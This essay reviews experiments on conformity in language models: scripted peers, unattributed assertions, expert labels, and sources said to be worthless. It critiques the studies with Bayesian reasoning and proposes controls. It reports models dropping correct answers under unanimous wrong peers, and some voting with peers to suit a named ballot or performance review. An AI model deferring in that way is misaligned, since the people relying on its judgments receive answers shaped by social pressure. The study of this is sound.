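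Some of those who yielded later said they had decided that the group must be right. Others had known the answer but did not want to stand out. Deutsch and Gerard called the first kind of influence informational and the second normative. If people yielded only to avoid standing out, paying them for right answers should reduce yielding, but the evidence is mixed. *The power of social influence*, a replication of Asch's study, cites one experiment in which individual rewards weakened conformity and another in which individual rewards led to more conformity than group rewards did.

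In the version for language models, the prompt contains a question, its answer options and a list of peers' answers, such as "Participant 1: C", with the same wrong letter on every line. The model then has to give its own answer. The experimenter invents the peers and writes their answers. Soffer and colleagues argue that this makes little difference to the model, which would also receive a real peer's answer as text. However, it removes any connection between the peers' answers and the truth, which makes the results hard to interpret.

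### Peers with a good or bad record

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, introduced BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions, and tested 11 models on it. Each model answered alone and then in the company of six scripted peers, under four protocols:

- Correct guidance: the peers give the right answer.
- Wrong guidance: the peers give a wrong answer.
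- Trust: the peers are right in earlier rounds, then wrong in the round that counts.
- Doubt: the peers are wrong in earlier rounds, then right in the round that counts.

For the last three protocols, Weng and colleagues define the conformity rate as the share of questions that a model answered correctly alone but incorrectly with peers. Across the largest models from each of five series, the rate averaged 23.5% under wrong guidance, 31.3% under trust and 47.2% under doubt. Models differed widely. Under wrong guidance, the rate was 10% for Llama 3.1 405B and 95.3% for the much smaller Qwen2 7B.

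The highest of the three averages comes from the doubt protocol, where the peers give the right answer in the final round. The "conformity rate" there measures how often a model abandons an answer that its peers share, rather than how often it conforms. Abandoning the answer may be sensible, because a model that can tell its peers were wrong in all five earlier rounds has reason to suspect an answer they support. In the trust protocol, a good record makes following more reasonable, and Llama 3 70B followed more often after five good rounds (44.4%) than after one (33.9%). In both protocols the peers change their behaviour in the round that is scored, so a model that learns from their record does worse.

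Weng and colleagues tried two remedies on Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B and measured each model's independence rate, the share of its initially right answers that stay right under both trust and doubt. System prompts that encouraged independent thinking raised the rate from 28.6% to 40.0% in Llama and from 57.6% to 68.6% in Qwen. Asking the model to double-check its answer raised Llama's rate to 68.5% but hardly changed Qwen's, and Qwen's conformity rate under trust rose from 30.5% to 45.0%. The independence prompts also made both models adopt fewer right answers under correct guidance. These prompts seem to have reduced the influence of all peers without making the models better at telling which ones to follow.

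### Confidence and presentation

In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) examined when a model changes its answer, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. In their simplest experiment, they showed the model one peer's answer, chosen from the model's own ranking of the options. The model changed its answer 48% of the time when the peer picked the model's second choice, 29% when the peer picked its last choice and 3% when the peer agreed with it.

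Cho and colleagues conclude that herding depends mainly on the gap between a model's confidence in itself and its "perceived confidence" in its peers. They define perceived confidence as the probability the model gave to the peer's answer before it saw the peer, so it contains no information about the peer. An agent that followed Bayes' rule would show the same pattern, because a message of fixed strength can overturn odds of 2:1 more easily than odds of 50:1. The result therefore shows that the model responds to its own confidence in the right direction, but not whether it responds by the right amount.

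Cho and colleagues found better evidence of a fault when they gave the model the same peer answers in several formats. When the prompt stated how many peers, or what percentage, supported each option, the model seldom changed its answer if most peers agreed with it and often did if most disagreed. When the prompt listed the peers individually, the model followed the majority less strictly and tended to keep its answer once three or more peers agreed with it, even if more disagreed. It also changed its answer more often when the disagreeing peers were listed first. Neither order nor format changes the strength of the evidence, so a rational agent would ignore both, however accurate the peers were.

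In another experiment, five copies of the model answered a question and then revised their answers after seeing one another's, with no peers scripted to be wrong. The share of answers that changed (the flip rate) reached 0.63 when the prompts described the peers as holding graduate degrees, gave reasons for each answer and listed the disagreeing peers first. Cho and colleagues had selected questions on which the model gave every option a probability below 0.8, so there was good reason to change many of these answers. The groups with the highest flip rate were also the most accurate after discussion.

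### Group labels and a dissenting ally

Soffer and colleagues tested 12 openly released models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks, including a version of Asch's line-comparison task drawn in text characters. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly alone. After seeing seven peers agree on a wrong answer, the models adopted it 13.3% of the time when they had to answer at once and 6.7% when the prompt asked them to reason first. Both rates are well below the 32% that Asch found in people.

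In other trials, the prompt assigned the model to a group and labelled each peer as a member of that group or another one. The table shows the share of answers that agreed with the wrong majority.

| Groups | Own group wrong | Other group wrong | Own group wrong, with reasoning | Other group wrong, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green, with no stated meaning | 16.4% | 4.2% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
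| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| Model's own family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% | 8.1% | 4.7% |

Labeling peers "Green" cut conformity by more than two-thirds compared with giving them no label, even though the label is unrelated to accuracy. A model might have grounds for trusting one model family over another, but it has none for trusting Green peers less. This error makes the models look more independent than they are, because they resisted the wrong answer based on who gave it and would presumably resist a right answer from the same peers. Reasoning removed most of the effect.

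Soffer and colleagues also replaced one of the seven peers with an ally who gave the right answer. Without group labels, this left average conformity practically unchanged, at 14.1%. They contrast this with the steep drop that Asch found in people, but evidence alone would not produce such a drop, since six peers against one are still a large majority. Models with at least 27 billion parameters behaved more like an agent that weighs votes. As the number of allies rose from none to five, conformity in these models fell from 7.1% to 6.0%, 4.3%, 1.3%, 0.3% and 0.2%. Conformity in the smaller models hardly changed until the right answers were close to outnumbering the wrong ones.

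The models adopted the wrong answer 16.7% of the time when all seven peers gave it, but 21.4% of the time when six peers from the model's own group gave it and an ally from the other group gave the right answer. This increase is difficult to defend, because it would make sense only if the other group's support counted against an answer, and nothing in the prompt suggested this. With reasoning, the rates were nearly equal, at 8.1% and 8.0%.

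### Is it easier to mislead a model than to correct it?

Peers can also help a model correct a wrong answer. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared harmful revisions (right to wrong) with beneficial ones (wrong to right) in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,500 questions alone, then answered again after seeing answers from six scripted peers, with its own first answer still visible. The peers were all right, all wrong or mixed. In the mixed panel, three gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

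| Model | Harmful revision, mixed peers | Harmful revision, all wrong | Beneficial revision, mixed peers | Beneficial revision, all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Unanimous wrong peers raised harmful revision by 47.3 percentage points compared with the mixed panel, while unanimous right peers raised beneficial revision by only 18.8. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

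Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures come from different questions, since a model can be misled only where it was right and corrected only where it was wrong. The questions it got wrong are probably harder, which they suggest may limit how much peers can help. But difficulty should usually make a model easier to correct, because it tends to be less sure of its wrong answers and can copy a peer's letter without solving the problem. Soffer and colleagues found that models followed their peers most on the tasks they found hardest. The exception is a question on which the model is confidently wrong. TruthfulQA, one of the seven datasets that Qu and colleagues used, may contain such questions because it targets common human misconceptions.

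The BenchForm results match what this reasoning predicts. Weng and colleagues list figures under both protocols for seven models. In six of them, the share of wrong answers that became right when peers were right was larger than the share of right answers that became wrong when peers were wrong. For Qwen2 72B, the shares were 56.1% and 28.9%. Weng and colleagues compared each model's answers with those it gave alone, not with those it gave alongside a mixed panel.

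The mixed panel probably accounts for much of the difference between the two studies, because it already favours the right answer. On a question with four options, three of the six peers give the right answer and one gives each wrong answer, so the right answer leads by two votes. If all six peers are right, the lead grows by four votes to six. If all six give the same wrong answer, the right answer goes from two votes ahead to six behind, a change of eight.

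Qu and colleagues report that unanimous right peers multiplied the odds of a beneficial revision by 5.2, and unanimous wrong peers multiplied the odds of a harmful one by 28.5. If every vote multiplies the odds by the same factor, the effect of changing eight votes should be the square of the effect of changing four, and the square of 5.2 is 27. Models that gave right and wrong votes equal weight would therefore produce about the reported asymmetry. With more than four options, the expected asymmetry is larger. This check is rough because it ignores moves to answers that no peer gave, but it leaves little sign that wrong agreement is more persuasive than right agreement.

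The final rates still differ by 11 points (62.9% against 51.5%), and some of this gap may come from the definitions. Any change to a right answer counts as harmful, but a change to a wrong answer counts as beneficial only if the new answer is right. A model that changes answers at random will therefore seem easier to mislead than to correct. Mistral changed 44.3% of its answers when all six peers said only that they were unsure. Qwen2.5, which nearly always followed a unanimous panel, was slightly easier to correct than to mislead.

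A cleaner test would use questions that a model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. The experimenter could then measure both kinds of revision on the same questions, using peers who all say they are unsure as the baseline.

Qu and colleagues also tried to reduce harmful revision. When all the peers were wrong, step-by-step reasoning cut it from 63.9% to 36.5%, and asking the model to reconsider its answer cut it to 41.2%. Like the BenchForm remedies, both methods also reduced beneficial revision. For example, asking the model to reconsider lowered it from 52.7% to 33.4% when all the peers were right.

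### Titles and experts

Qu and colleagues gave some peers a title, such as "team leader" or "research director". One title in a unanimous panel had about the same small effect whether the peers were right or wrong. It raised beneficial revision (when the peers were right) from 51.5% to 54.0%, and harmful revision (when they were wrong) from 62.9% to 65.0%.

They also increased the number of titled peers from one to five. The rate at which models moved towards those peers' answer rose by about 30 points when the answer was right and 28 points when it was wrong. However, the untitled peers always gave the opposite answer, so each additional title also moved one vote to the titled peers' side. With five titled peers the vote was five to one, and that majority might have had much the same effect without any titles.

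An equal pull towards right and wrong answers isn't a fault in itself either, because an agent that doesn't know the answer can't follow a research director only when the director is right. Giving the director's answer extra weight is reasonable if peers with that title are right more often, but the experiment doesn't show whether they are.

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, compared human experts with friends and with other language models. Four models answered 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets. The prompt said that one, three, five or nine members of one of these groups had all given a certain answer, which was right half of the time. With nine sources, the models gave the wrong answer they were shown at these rates:

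| Questions | Nine experts wrong | Nine language models wrong | Error rate without peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10% to 12% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 39.0% | 15.5% | 4% to 11% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13% to 38% |

The last column is the independent baseline, which comes from the models' accuracy alone. A model that gets a yes-or-no question wrong by itself matches the wrong peers without being influenced by them. Over this baseline, nine unanimous language models added only about five percentage points of error on reading comprehension.

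When one expert and one language model disagreed, the models being tested rarely changed their answers. When they did, they moved towards the expert 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the dataset. When a friend replaced the expert, they moved towards the friend only 28% to 40% of the time. In groups of nine, friends had about the same influence as other language models. Being human gave a source no advantage, so the word "expert" probably produced the effect. The study did not test this directly, because it did not include a language model described as an expert.

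The stated answers were right only half the time, so Bajaj and Tiganj argue that the models were reacting to how the prompt described the source and not to its reliability. But the models had no way to know how often the answers were right. The paper's example prompts say that nine domain experts agreed, which would be strong evidence outside an experiment.

The researchers also measured how much weight one model, Llama 3.3 70B, gave to each kind of source. When the sources gave a wrong answer to a reading question, nine experts raised the model's log-odds for that answer by 7.97, nine language models by 3.70 and nine friends by 2.31. If the sources are independent, Bayes' rule would give the same shifts for modest estimates of how often each source is right: 71% for an expert, 60% for a language model and 56% for a friend.

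### What a rational agent would do

The main objection to these experiments is that a conformity rate does not measure irrationality. Suppose a question has two options, and seven independent peers, each right 70% of the time, choose A. Each peer has a likelihood ratio of 7:3, and seven of them together give

(7/3)^7, or about 377:1 in favour of A

An agent that is right 80% of the time and has chosen B puts the odds against A at only 4:1. Seeing its peers' answers moves the odds to 94:1 in favour of A, so it should switch, and will be right 99% of the time when it does. It should still switch if one peer agrees with it, because six peers against one give odds of 69:1 in favour of A. An agent that ignores a single ally may therefore be behaving rationally.

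Real peers of this quality would all be wrong on about one question in 4,600. The experimenter makes them wrong on every question used to measure conformity, so an agent that always follows them would have a conformity rate of 100%, even though following them was the best choice given its evidence.

An agent would need a low opinion of its peers' accuracy, or near certainty about its own answer, to keep that answer. The table shows how accurate seven independent peers must be before an agent should adopt their answer, again with two options.

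| Agent's own accuracy | Odds the peers must overcome | Peers' accuracy above which the agent should follow |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4:1 | 55% |
| 95% | 19:1 | 60% |
| 99% | 99:1 | 66% |
| 99.9% | 999:1 | 73% |

Agreement is even stronger evidence when there are more than two options. If there are four options and a peer's mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong ones, the answer of a peer who is right 70% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 7:1 over any other option. Combining the ratios of several peers assumes that they make mistakes independently. With two options, seven copies of the same peer give odds of only 7:3, so an agent that is right 80% of the time should keep its own answer.

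The sample prompts that Soffer, Qu and Bajaj and their colleagues print do not state how accurate the peers are or whether they answered independently. The model has to guess both, and so does a reader who wants to call its choice irrational.

### When the model knows the answer

However, a model that knows the answer should resist its peers. If it is 99.99% certain that 12 is even, its odds are 9,999:1, which the seven peers in the example could not overturn. And if the peers give an answer that is obviously wrong, a rational agent should conclude that they are careless, copying one another or part of a test.

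This reply works only if the experimenter can show that the model knew the answer. Bajaj and Tiganj scored every question, including those the models got wrong alone, and Cho and colleagues chose uncertain questions for their group experiment. The conformity rates in BenchForm and Soffer's study, and Qu's harmful revision rate, are better measures because they count only questions the model first got right. Qu, Soffer and their colleagues also used settings that make a model give its most probable answer every time, so a model that switched was reacting to something in the new prompt, though possibly only to the repeated letter and not to the peers.

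Even so, a model can get a question right once by guessing. When answering alone, models with up to 4 billion parameters got 48% of Soffer's three-option line questions right. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options, these models knew 22% of the answers and guessed another 26% correctly. More than half of the questions that passed the filter would then have been lucky guesses, and an agent that has only guessed should follow almost any informative peer.

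Models with at least 27 billion parameters solved 96% of the line questions, and the same calculation implies that only about 2% of their right answers were lucky guesses. The results for these models best support the reply, but the models mostly resisted their peers' wrong answers. Across the tasks on which Soffer and colleagues varied the number of allies, these models adopted a unanimous wrong answer 7.1% of the time when answering immediately and 2.6% of the time when reasoning first. They probably followed their peers too readily in some of those cases, but they did not know every answer on the harder tasks.

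An experimenter could establish more firmly what a model knows by asking each question many times, with different wordings and option orders, and keeping only the questions the model always gets right. The experimenter could also use problems whose answers the model can check, such as Kawada and Kellis's logic puzzles. Those puzzles gave stronger evidence of a fault than any of these conformity rates.

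### Discussion or a vote

A designer can avoid the problem by having agents vote without ever seeing one another's answers. Whether this is better than discussion is still unsettled. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) cite 2025 work by Choi and colleagues and by Kaesberg and colleagues as showing that discussion often does no better than a simple majority vote.

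On factual questions in the five-agent experiment by Cho and colleagues, groups agreed more often after the discussion with the highest flip rate than when members reasoned step by step without seeing one another's answers, but their agreed answers were less often right. The groups that discussed the question agreed 54% of the time and were right in about 54% of those cases, while the independent reasoners agreed 28% of the time and were right in about 82% of those cases. A group counted as right only if all five members agreed on the right answer, and by that rule the discussion groups scored 29% and the independent reasoners 23%. A majority vote needs only three members out of five, so the independent reasoners would have scored at least 23% under it and might well have overtaken the discussion groups.

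Tak and colleagues had groups of three models solve versions of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. The models answered alone first, then discussed the puzzle in a chat and could revise their answers or leave. Discussion raised the average member's score by 0.02 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the models. In 500 human group chats about the same task, the gain was 0.12. The models followed majorities more than people did, settled on an answer earlier and brought up less of the information that only one member had.

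These gains are measured against the members' own first answers. The published figures also allow a rough comparison with a majority vote. At least two of the three models started with the right answer in 1,442 of 5,700 groups, so a vote would have been right about 25% of the time, or 29% if ties were broken at random. On average, about 40% of members who started with a wrong answer ended with the right one, and about 42% of those who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. This implies that about 45% of members were right after discussion.

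That is a large advantage, though the estimate ignores differences between the types of group. The discussions also used hundreds of additional tokens, and a fair comparison would give voters the same allowance, as longer reasoning or more votes. Most of the models also got the puzzle wrong alone, and voting can't help much then because it amplifies the majority's existing answer.

Discussion lowered scores in the groups where a vote would have worked. When two of the three members started with the right answer, the average score after discussion was 0.85, and when all three did, it was 0.90. A vote would have scored 1 in both cases. Discussion helped only the groups in which at most one member had started with the right answer.

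Before seeing each other's choices, the three models in this experiment gave the same answer in 1,785 groups, and that answer was wrong in 1,242 of them. If a designer had the agents vote when they agreed and discuss only when they disagreed, the system would have accepted those 1,242 wrong answers without discussion.

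## Whether the copying is a response to peers at all

A prompt that lists seven peers who all chose C also contains the letter C seven times. If a model then switches to C, it may be responding to the peers, to the repeated answer, or to being asked the question again. It may even recognise Asch's conformity experiment and answer accordingly. Experimenters can separate these explanations by keeping the answer the same and changing the surrounding text.

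### The same answer without a speaker

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested six openly released models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on seven sets of multiple-choice questions. They asked each question twice. The first time, the prompt contained only the question and its options, and they recorded the model's probability for each option. The second time, they added the model's first answer and some new text to the prompt. The model always gave its most probable answer, so chance played no part in any change of answer.

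In the main conditions, the new text was six lines asserting the same wrong answer, the one that the model itself had found most plausible. Only the source varied:

- No speaker: each line read "The answer is B", under a heading that said only that this text had appeared before the model's final answer.
- People: "Person 1: The answer is B", and so on.
- Named peers: "Alice: I'm fairly sure it's B."
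- Experts: a panel of expert professors, with lines such as "Expert 1: The answer is B".

Hu and Qu measured harmful revision and also how many wrong answers the models corrected when all six lines gave the right answer. The first two rows of the table are baselines, in which the added text proposed no answer.

| Added text | Right answers that became wrong (text asserts a wrong answer) | Wrong answers that became right (text asserts the right answer) |
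|---|---|---|
| Request to double-check | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| No speaker | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| People | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Named peers | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| Experts | 79.4% | 78.4% |

If the effects add, the 79.4% for experts consists of 10.3 points from asking again, 9.4 from the extra lines, 46.8 from the asserted answer and 12.9 from the expert panel. Named peers added almost nothing to the effect of the bare assertion, and an answer from numbered people had less effect than one with no speaker.

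However, the averages hide differences between models. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both respond to the speaker, but in opposite directions. Attributing the answer to numbered people lowered harmful revision from 91.8% to 60.9% in Qwen2.5 7B but raised it from 68.6% to 77.8% in Llama 3.1 8B.

Hu and Qu checked whether the wording or format of the lines explained the result. Paraphrasing each line barely changed the rate of harmful revision (65.9%), while asserting an option that didn't exist reduced it to 15.2%. They also hid the answer options from two of the models, and the rate of harmful revision with no speaker was 75.4%. That was only 26.5 points higher than the rate after a plain request to double-check, which implies that the request alone turned about 49% of right answers into wrong ones.

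When the six lines repeated the right answer without attributing it to a speaker, the models still abandoned 25.7% of the answers they had initially got right, which fits neither copying nor weighing evidence. Some of the 66.5% may therefore be an effect of adding text, regardless of the answer it proposes.

### What a bare assertion is worth

Copying may still be justified even though the effect is large when the answer has no speaker. A line stating the answer could come from an answer key, a document or an earlier step in the program, and a model has some reason to think the line is in the prompt for a purpose. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat the assertion as evidence, which would make most of the effect informational in Deutsch and Gerard's sense.

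Agents can herd even if they are responding to text rather than to a peer. An agent's answer usually reaches the next agent as text, and if the next agent adopts it, any error in it spreads in either case. The distinction matters for explaining the copying and choosing a remedy. Telling agents to resist social pressure may do little if they are mainly responding to the text.

Further results suggest that the models gave the text too much weight. They changed a right first answer in 52% to 70% of cases even when they had given it a probability above 0.99. If those probabilities were accurate, a source on a four-option question would have to be right more than 97% of the time to justify the change. Hu and Qu did not adjust the probabilities to match the models' accuracy, so the true requirement may be lower.

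The second result comes from a test that presented the same assertion with six different labels describing its source. The two models abandoned 98.7% of their right answers when the label named an expert, 91.5% when it named a person and 85.3% when it named a database. They still abandoned 52.0% when the label described the text as an unrelated random string. On the same sets of questions, they abandoned only 7.5% when asked to double-check. The models may have doubted the random-string label, since random characters rarely form an English sentence, but doubting the label would give them little reason to believe the assertion.

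Asking a model why it changed its answer won't reveal the cause. Hu and Qu collected explanations for harmful changes and had another model classify them. When there was no speaker, 95.0% of the explanations were arguments from the subject matter of the question, and only 1.4% were acknowledgments that the model had reconsidered.

### Models that recognise the experiment

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) makes a different criticism, aimed at studies that use groups of language models to simulate human society. Its title stands for six requirements:

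- Profile: agents differ in background, personality or values.
- Interaction: agents respond to what other agents do, not to figures that the experimenter supplies.
- Memory: agents retain what happened earlier and update it.
- Minimal control: the instructions don't push agents towards the expected result.
- Unawareness: agents can't tell what the experiment is testing.
- Realism: the study compares its results with data from real people.

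The paper reviewed 576 studies and found that only 14 met all six requirements. To test whether models were unaware of a study's purpose, it gave each study's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked them to work out the purpose. They succeeded in 65.2% of cases overall and in about 84% of cases from studies of conformity and peer influence. The paper argues that a model that recognises a classic experiment may produce the textbook result instead of responding to its peers.

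It then redesigned the herd experiment by Cho and colleagues, in which GPT-4o-mini read a fixed statement of what others had chosen. In the new version, the same model joined a round-table discussion with other agents instructed to favour a particular answer. The model had to infer the group's view from a four-turn conversation before deciding whether to change its answer.

*The PIMMUR Principles* reports that herding became significantly weaker and disappeared in some configurations, and concludes that the original effect was probably an artefact of the method. The reported reduction is more modest than this suggests, because the odds of changing an answer differed between the two designs by a factor of 1.54, which would reduce a rate of 48% to about 37%. About nine in ten of the 2,152 questions were about social situations, so the average is weak evidence about difficult factual questions.

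The redesign also changed too much at once to show that recognition caused the original effect. Conversation can make the peers' views unclear or expose how weak their reasons are. A rational agent would then follow them less, even if it did not recognize the Asch experiment. The paper tested some requirements separately in another experiment, on friendships and enmities among three agents, where hiding the purpose had a large effect and adding interaction alone had almost none. The paper made no such comparison for herding.

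Recognising the experiment may not increase conformity either. A model that identifies Asch's experiment should also have learned that the other participants are planted and their answers wrong, which is a good reason to ignore them. A model that can name an experiment when asked may not recognise it while answering a question. The recognition test also used newer and more capable models than GPT-4o-mini, so it can't show what that model recognised.

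Herding is unlikely to be only a reaction to fixed text, given the evidence from agents that do interact. Models often changed their answers in the group experiments by Cho, Tak and their colleagues, and agents in simulated song markets herd strongly when they see what earlier agents chose. Not all of these designs satisfy the PIMMUR requirements, but the peers' choices come from other agents rather than a script.

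The paper does not apply its principles to studies of whether a group of machines shows some behaviour, unless those studies make claims about people. Many working systems give an agent a short text listing other agents' answers, which is what the redesign removed. For someone building such a system, the fixed-text experiment may be more realistic than the round table.

### Copying to fit in

Another way to test whether models respond to peers is to keep the peers' answers the same and change the consequences of disagreeing. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) told six models that they were in a meeting of 20 participants who would decide by majority vote whether to display an apple or a banana. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and reported that several other participants preferred the other. Versions of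 the prompt differed by a sentence or two.

In the first comparison, the ballot was either secret or named. Peers' opinions are equally informative in both cases, so a rational agent that cares only about choosing the better fruit should vote the same way. Four of the six models followed their peers more often in the named ballot. Five followed more often when the prompt said the vote would count in a performance review than when it said the vote would not count. Four followed regular teammates they would work with again more often than strangers they would never meet again. Llama 3.1 70B was not among these four because it already followed its peers in every named ballot.

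Evidence about the fruit does not easily explain these differences. It may still be rational for an agent that wants a good review or a pleasant working relationship to vote this way, but a designer who wants independent judgments would not want agents to vote for those reasons. The size of the effects is uncertain. Bito and colleagues ran each prompt 120 times, but five of the six models used settings that produce nearly the same answer every time, so the repetitions add little. All the printed prompts also concern the same two fruits.

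The study then varied what the peers knew. In one version they had inspected the room and noted its wall colour and lighting, and in the other they had not seen it. Knowledgeable peers increased copying in five of the six models, so these models respond to information. However, the discussion of the results covers only this increase, which doesn't show how often the models follow peers who know nothing. Llama 3.1 70B again gives the most suggestive result. It always followed its peers in named ballots, although nothing in those prompts indicated that the peers knew more than it did.

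Even if agents often copied uninformed peers, it would be hard to judge whether the copying was rational here, because the vote has no right answer. Peers who have never seen the room still have tastes, and an agent may want the group to get the fruit that most of its members like. A question with a right answer would remove this reason to copy.

### Sources that are said to know nothing

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) used such questions to test two small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. They gave each model a four-option question and the answer of a predictor with a stated accuracy. The models were told that when the predictor was wrong, it was equally likely to choose any of the three wrong options. Each model answered every question hundreds of times with and without the prediction, always from a fresh prompt.

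If the predictor is right with probability r, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds for the predicted option by

3r / (1 − r)

At 25% accuracy, this factor is 1, because the predictor is only guessing and so its answer should have no effect. Below 25%, a rational agent should move away from the prediction, and at 0% it should never choose the predicted option.

Both models followed the predictor even when the prompt said that it was always wrong. Without a prediction, they chose a given option 49% of the time. When a predictor with a stated accuracy of 0% picked that option, Gemma chose it 73% of the time and Qwen 79%. At a stated accuracy of 25%, the prediction multiplied Gemma's odds of choosing the option by about 4.8 on average. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the odds by about 360, but it multiplied them by 4.3 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma.

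The predicted option was right on 40.5% of Gemma's questions and 44% of Qwen's, whatever accuracy the prompt stated. On those questions, a model that could identify the right answer had grounds to discount a prompt that called the predictor always wrong. But it could then have kept its own answer, which would have left the rate near 49%. The rate instead rose by 24 to 30 points.

This is more direct evidence of copying without good reason than any conformity rate, because the prompt rules out the usual justification. It also agrees with the earlier finding that Gemma 3 12B often deferred to an adviser no more accurate than a coin toss. Both models could use explicit negative information, since they moved away from an option when a professor said it was not the answer. But they apparently either failed to work out what low accuracy implied or did not act on it.

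Other descriptions of the source had some effect. A suggestion from the user's dog multiplied the odds for an option by at least seven, about as much as one from a friend. A suggestion from a malicious actor trying to mislead the model multiplied them by about 1.6, so the models heavily discounted a hostile source but still moved slightly towards its answer on average. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found a similar insensitivity to the source of a social norm. Eight models followed the norm in 80% to 88% of cases, whether an executive had imposed it or a few people had mentioned it casually. These cases have no right answer, so the result cannot show how much weight the norm deserved.

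The dog experiment also bears on the prior weight, which Kawada and Kellis put well below 1 in their main arithmetic test. Guo and colleagues estimated a slope that is nearly equivalent to this weight. It was 0.9 to 1.1 for suggestions from a professor, a friend and a dog, when the initial probability was between 0.1 and 0.9. Their models kept almost all of their initial confidence and went wrong by adding too much for the suggestion. Their method allows for random error in the measured probabilities, so the result gives some support to the suspicion that such error lowered the earlier estimates. But they also used different models, which reasoned before answering, and this may explain the gap.

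Training might produce this habit. Guo and colleagues rewarded a very small model for choosing whatever answer a hint named, and the reward was the same whether the hint came from an informative source or a worthless one. The model learned to follow both, though it followed the informative source more. The researchers do not claim that commercial models acquired the habit this way.

### Five controls

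An experimenter who wants to show that agents copy their peers without good reason needs several comparisons, because each rules out a different explanation.

| What the agent sees | Explanation that the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| The question with no peers | It would have given the same answer anyway |
| A request to reconsider, with no answer proposed | It changes its answer whenever someone asks again |
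| The peers' answer with no speaker | It responds to the text, whoever wrote it |
| Peers known to be guessing | It copies because the peers have useful information |
| Peers of known accuracy, from poor to excellent | It gives the peers the weight that their accuracy justifies |

The version with no peers should include many attempts at each question, so that a lucky first guess doesn't pass for knowledge.

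The request to reconsider should be paired with neutral text as long as the peers' messages, since neutral reminders nearly doubled harmful revision in Hu and Qu's experiment. Experimenters can avoid the request by starting each answer from a fresh prompt, as Guo and colleagues did, but they must still account for the effect of the extra text. The version that doesn't attribute the assertions to a speaker should keep their number and wording the same. The analysis should report each model separately, because naming a speaker can make one model more likely to copy and another less likely.

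If the peers are meant to be uninformed, the experimenter should tell the agent that they chose at random. Peers who have not seen the room, or are not experts, might still know something useful. The experimenter could also ask the agent how often it thinks such peers are right. An agent that answers correctly but copies them anyway is making a different mistake from one that misunderstood the description.

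If the prompt gives the peers' accuracy, the peers should be right that often. Otherwise, a capable agent may notice the discrepancy and rightly distrust the prompt. An experimenter who also knows the agent's accuracy when it works alone can then run the rational expectations test.

None of the experiments described so far includes all five comparisons. Hu and Qu ran the first three, and their random string comes close to the fourth. Guo and colleagues ran the first, fourth and fifth. Only the fifth can show that an agent follows its peers too little. An agent that ignored every message would do well in the other four, and the models in the trading game would have looked rational in them, even though they followed their own signals when they should have herded.

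## Whether models count copies as independent evidence

An agent that knows how accurate each of its peers is can still misjudge the group if it doesn't know whether they reached their answers separately. Treating repeated or related reports as separate evidence is a mistake economists call correlation neglect. An agent that makes this mistake will follow large groups too readily, even if it gives each individual peer the right weight.

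People often mistake copies for independent evidence. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Enke and Zimmermann found in experiments that people double-count information that reaches them from a common source by several routes. Yousif, Aboody and Keil described a similar failure in *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), where people did not distinguish true consensus from false. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) showed that repeated transmission can give a view influence unrelated to its accuracy. Newsrooms guard against this mistake by requiring two sources, which *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) points out means two independent sources, not two publications.

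### What seven related peers are worth

In the earlier example, seven peers who are each right 70% of the time all choose A, while an agent that is right 80% of the time has chosen B. The agent should switch if the peers worked independently, but not if six of them copied the seventh. In that case, the peers together provide only one peer's evidence, which gives odds of 2.33:1 for A. Combined with the agent's own 4:1 for B, the odds are 1.71:1 for B, so an agent that keeps its answer will be right 63% of the time.

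Most groups fall somewhere between these extremes. Imagine that all seven peers read the same source, which is right with probability a, and that each peer independently misreads it with probability e. A peer is right if it reads a correct source correctly or misreads a wrong one, so

accuracy of one peer = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

When all seven choose A, the odds in favour of A are

[a(1 − e)^7 + (1 − a)e^7] ÷ [(1 − a)(1 − e)^7 + a × e^7]

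If the source is less reliable but its readers are more careful, each peer's accuracy can stay at 70% while the peers become more alike. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives the values of a and e that produce a chosen correlation between one peer being right and another being right. The table applies the paper's equations to the seven peers.

| Correlation between peers | Source is right | Each peer misreads it | Odds for A from seven peers | Best choice for the agent |
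|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30% | 377:1 | A |
| 0.1 | 90% | 25% | 9.5:1 | A |
| 0.3 | 81% | 18% | 4.3:1 | A, narrowly |
| 0.6 | 75% | 9% | 2.9:1 | B |
| 1 | 70% | 0% | 2.33:1 | B |

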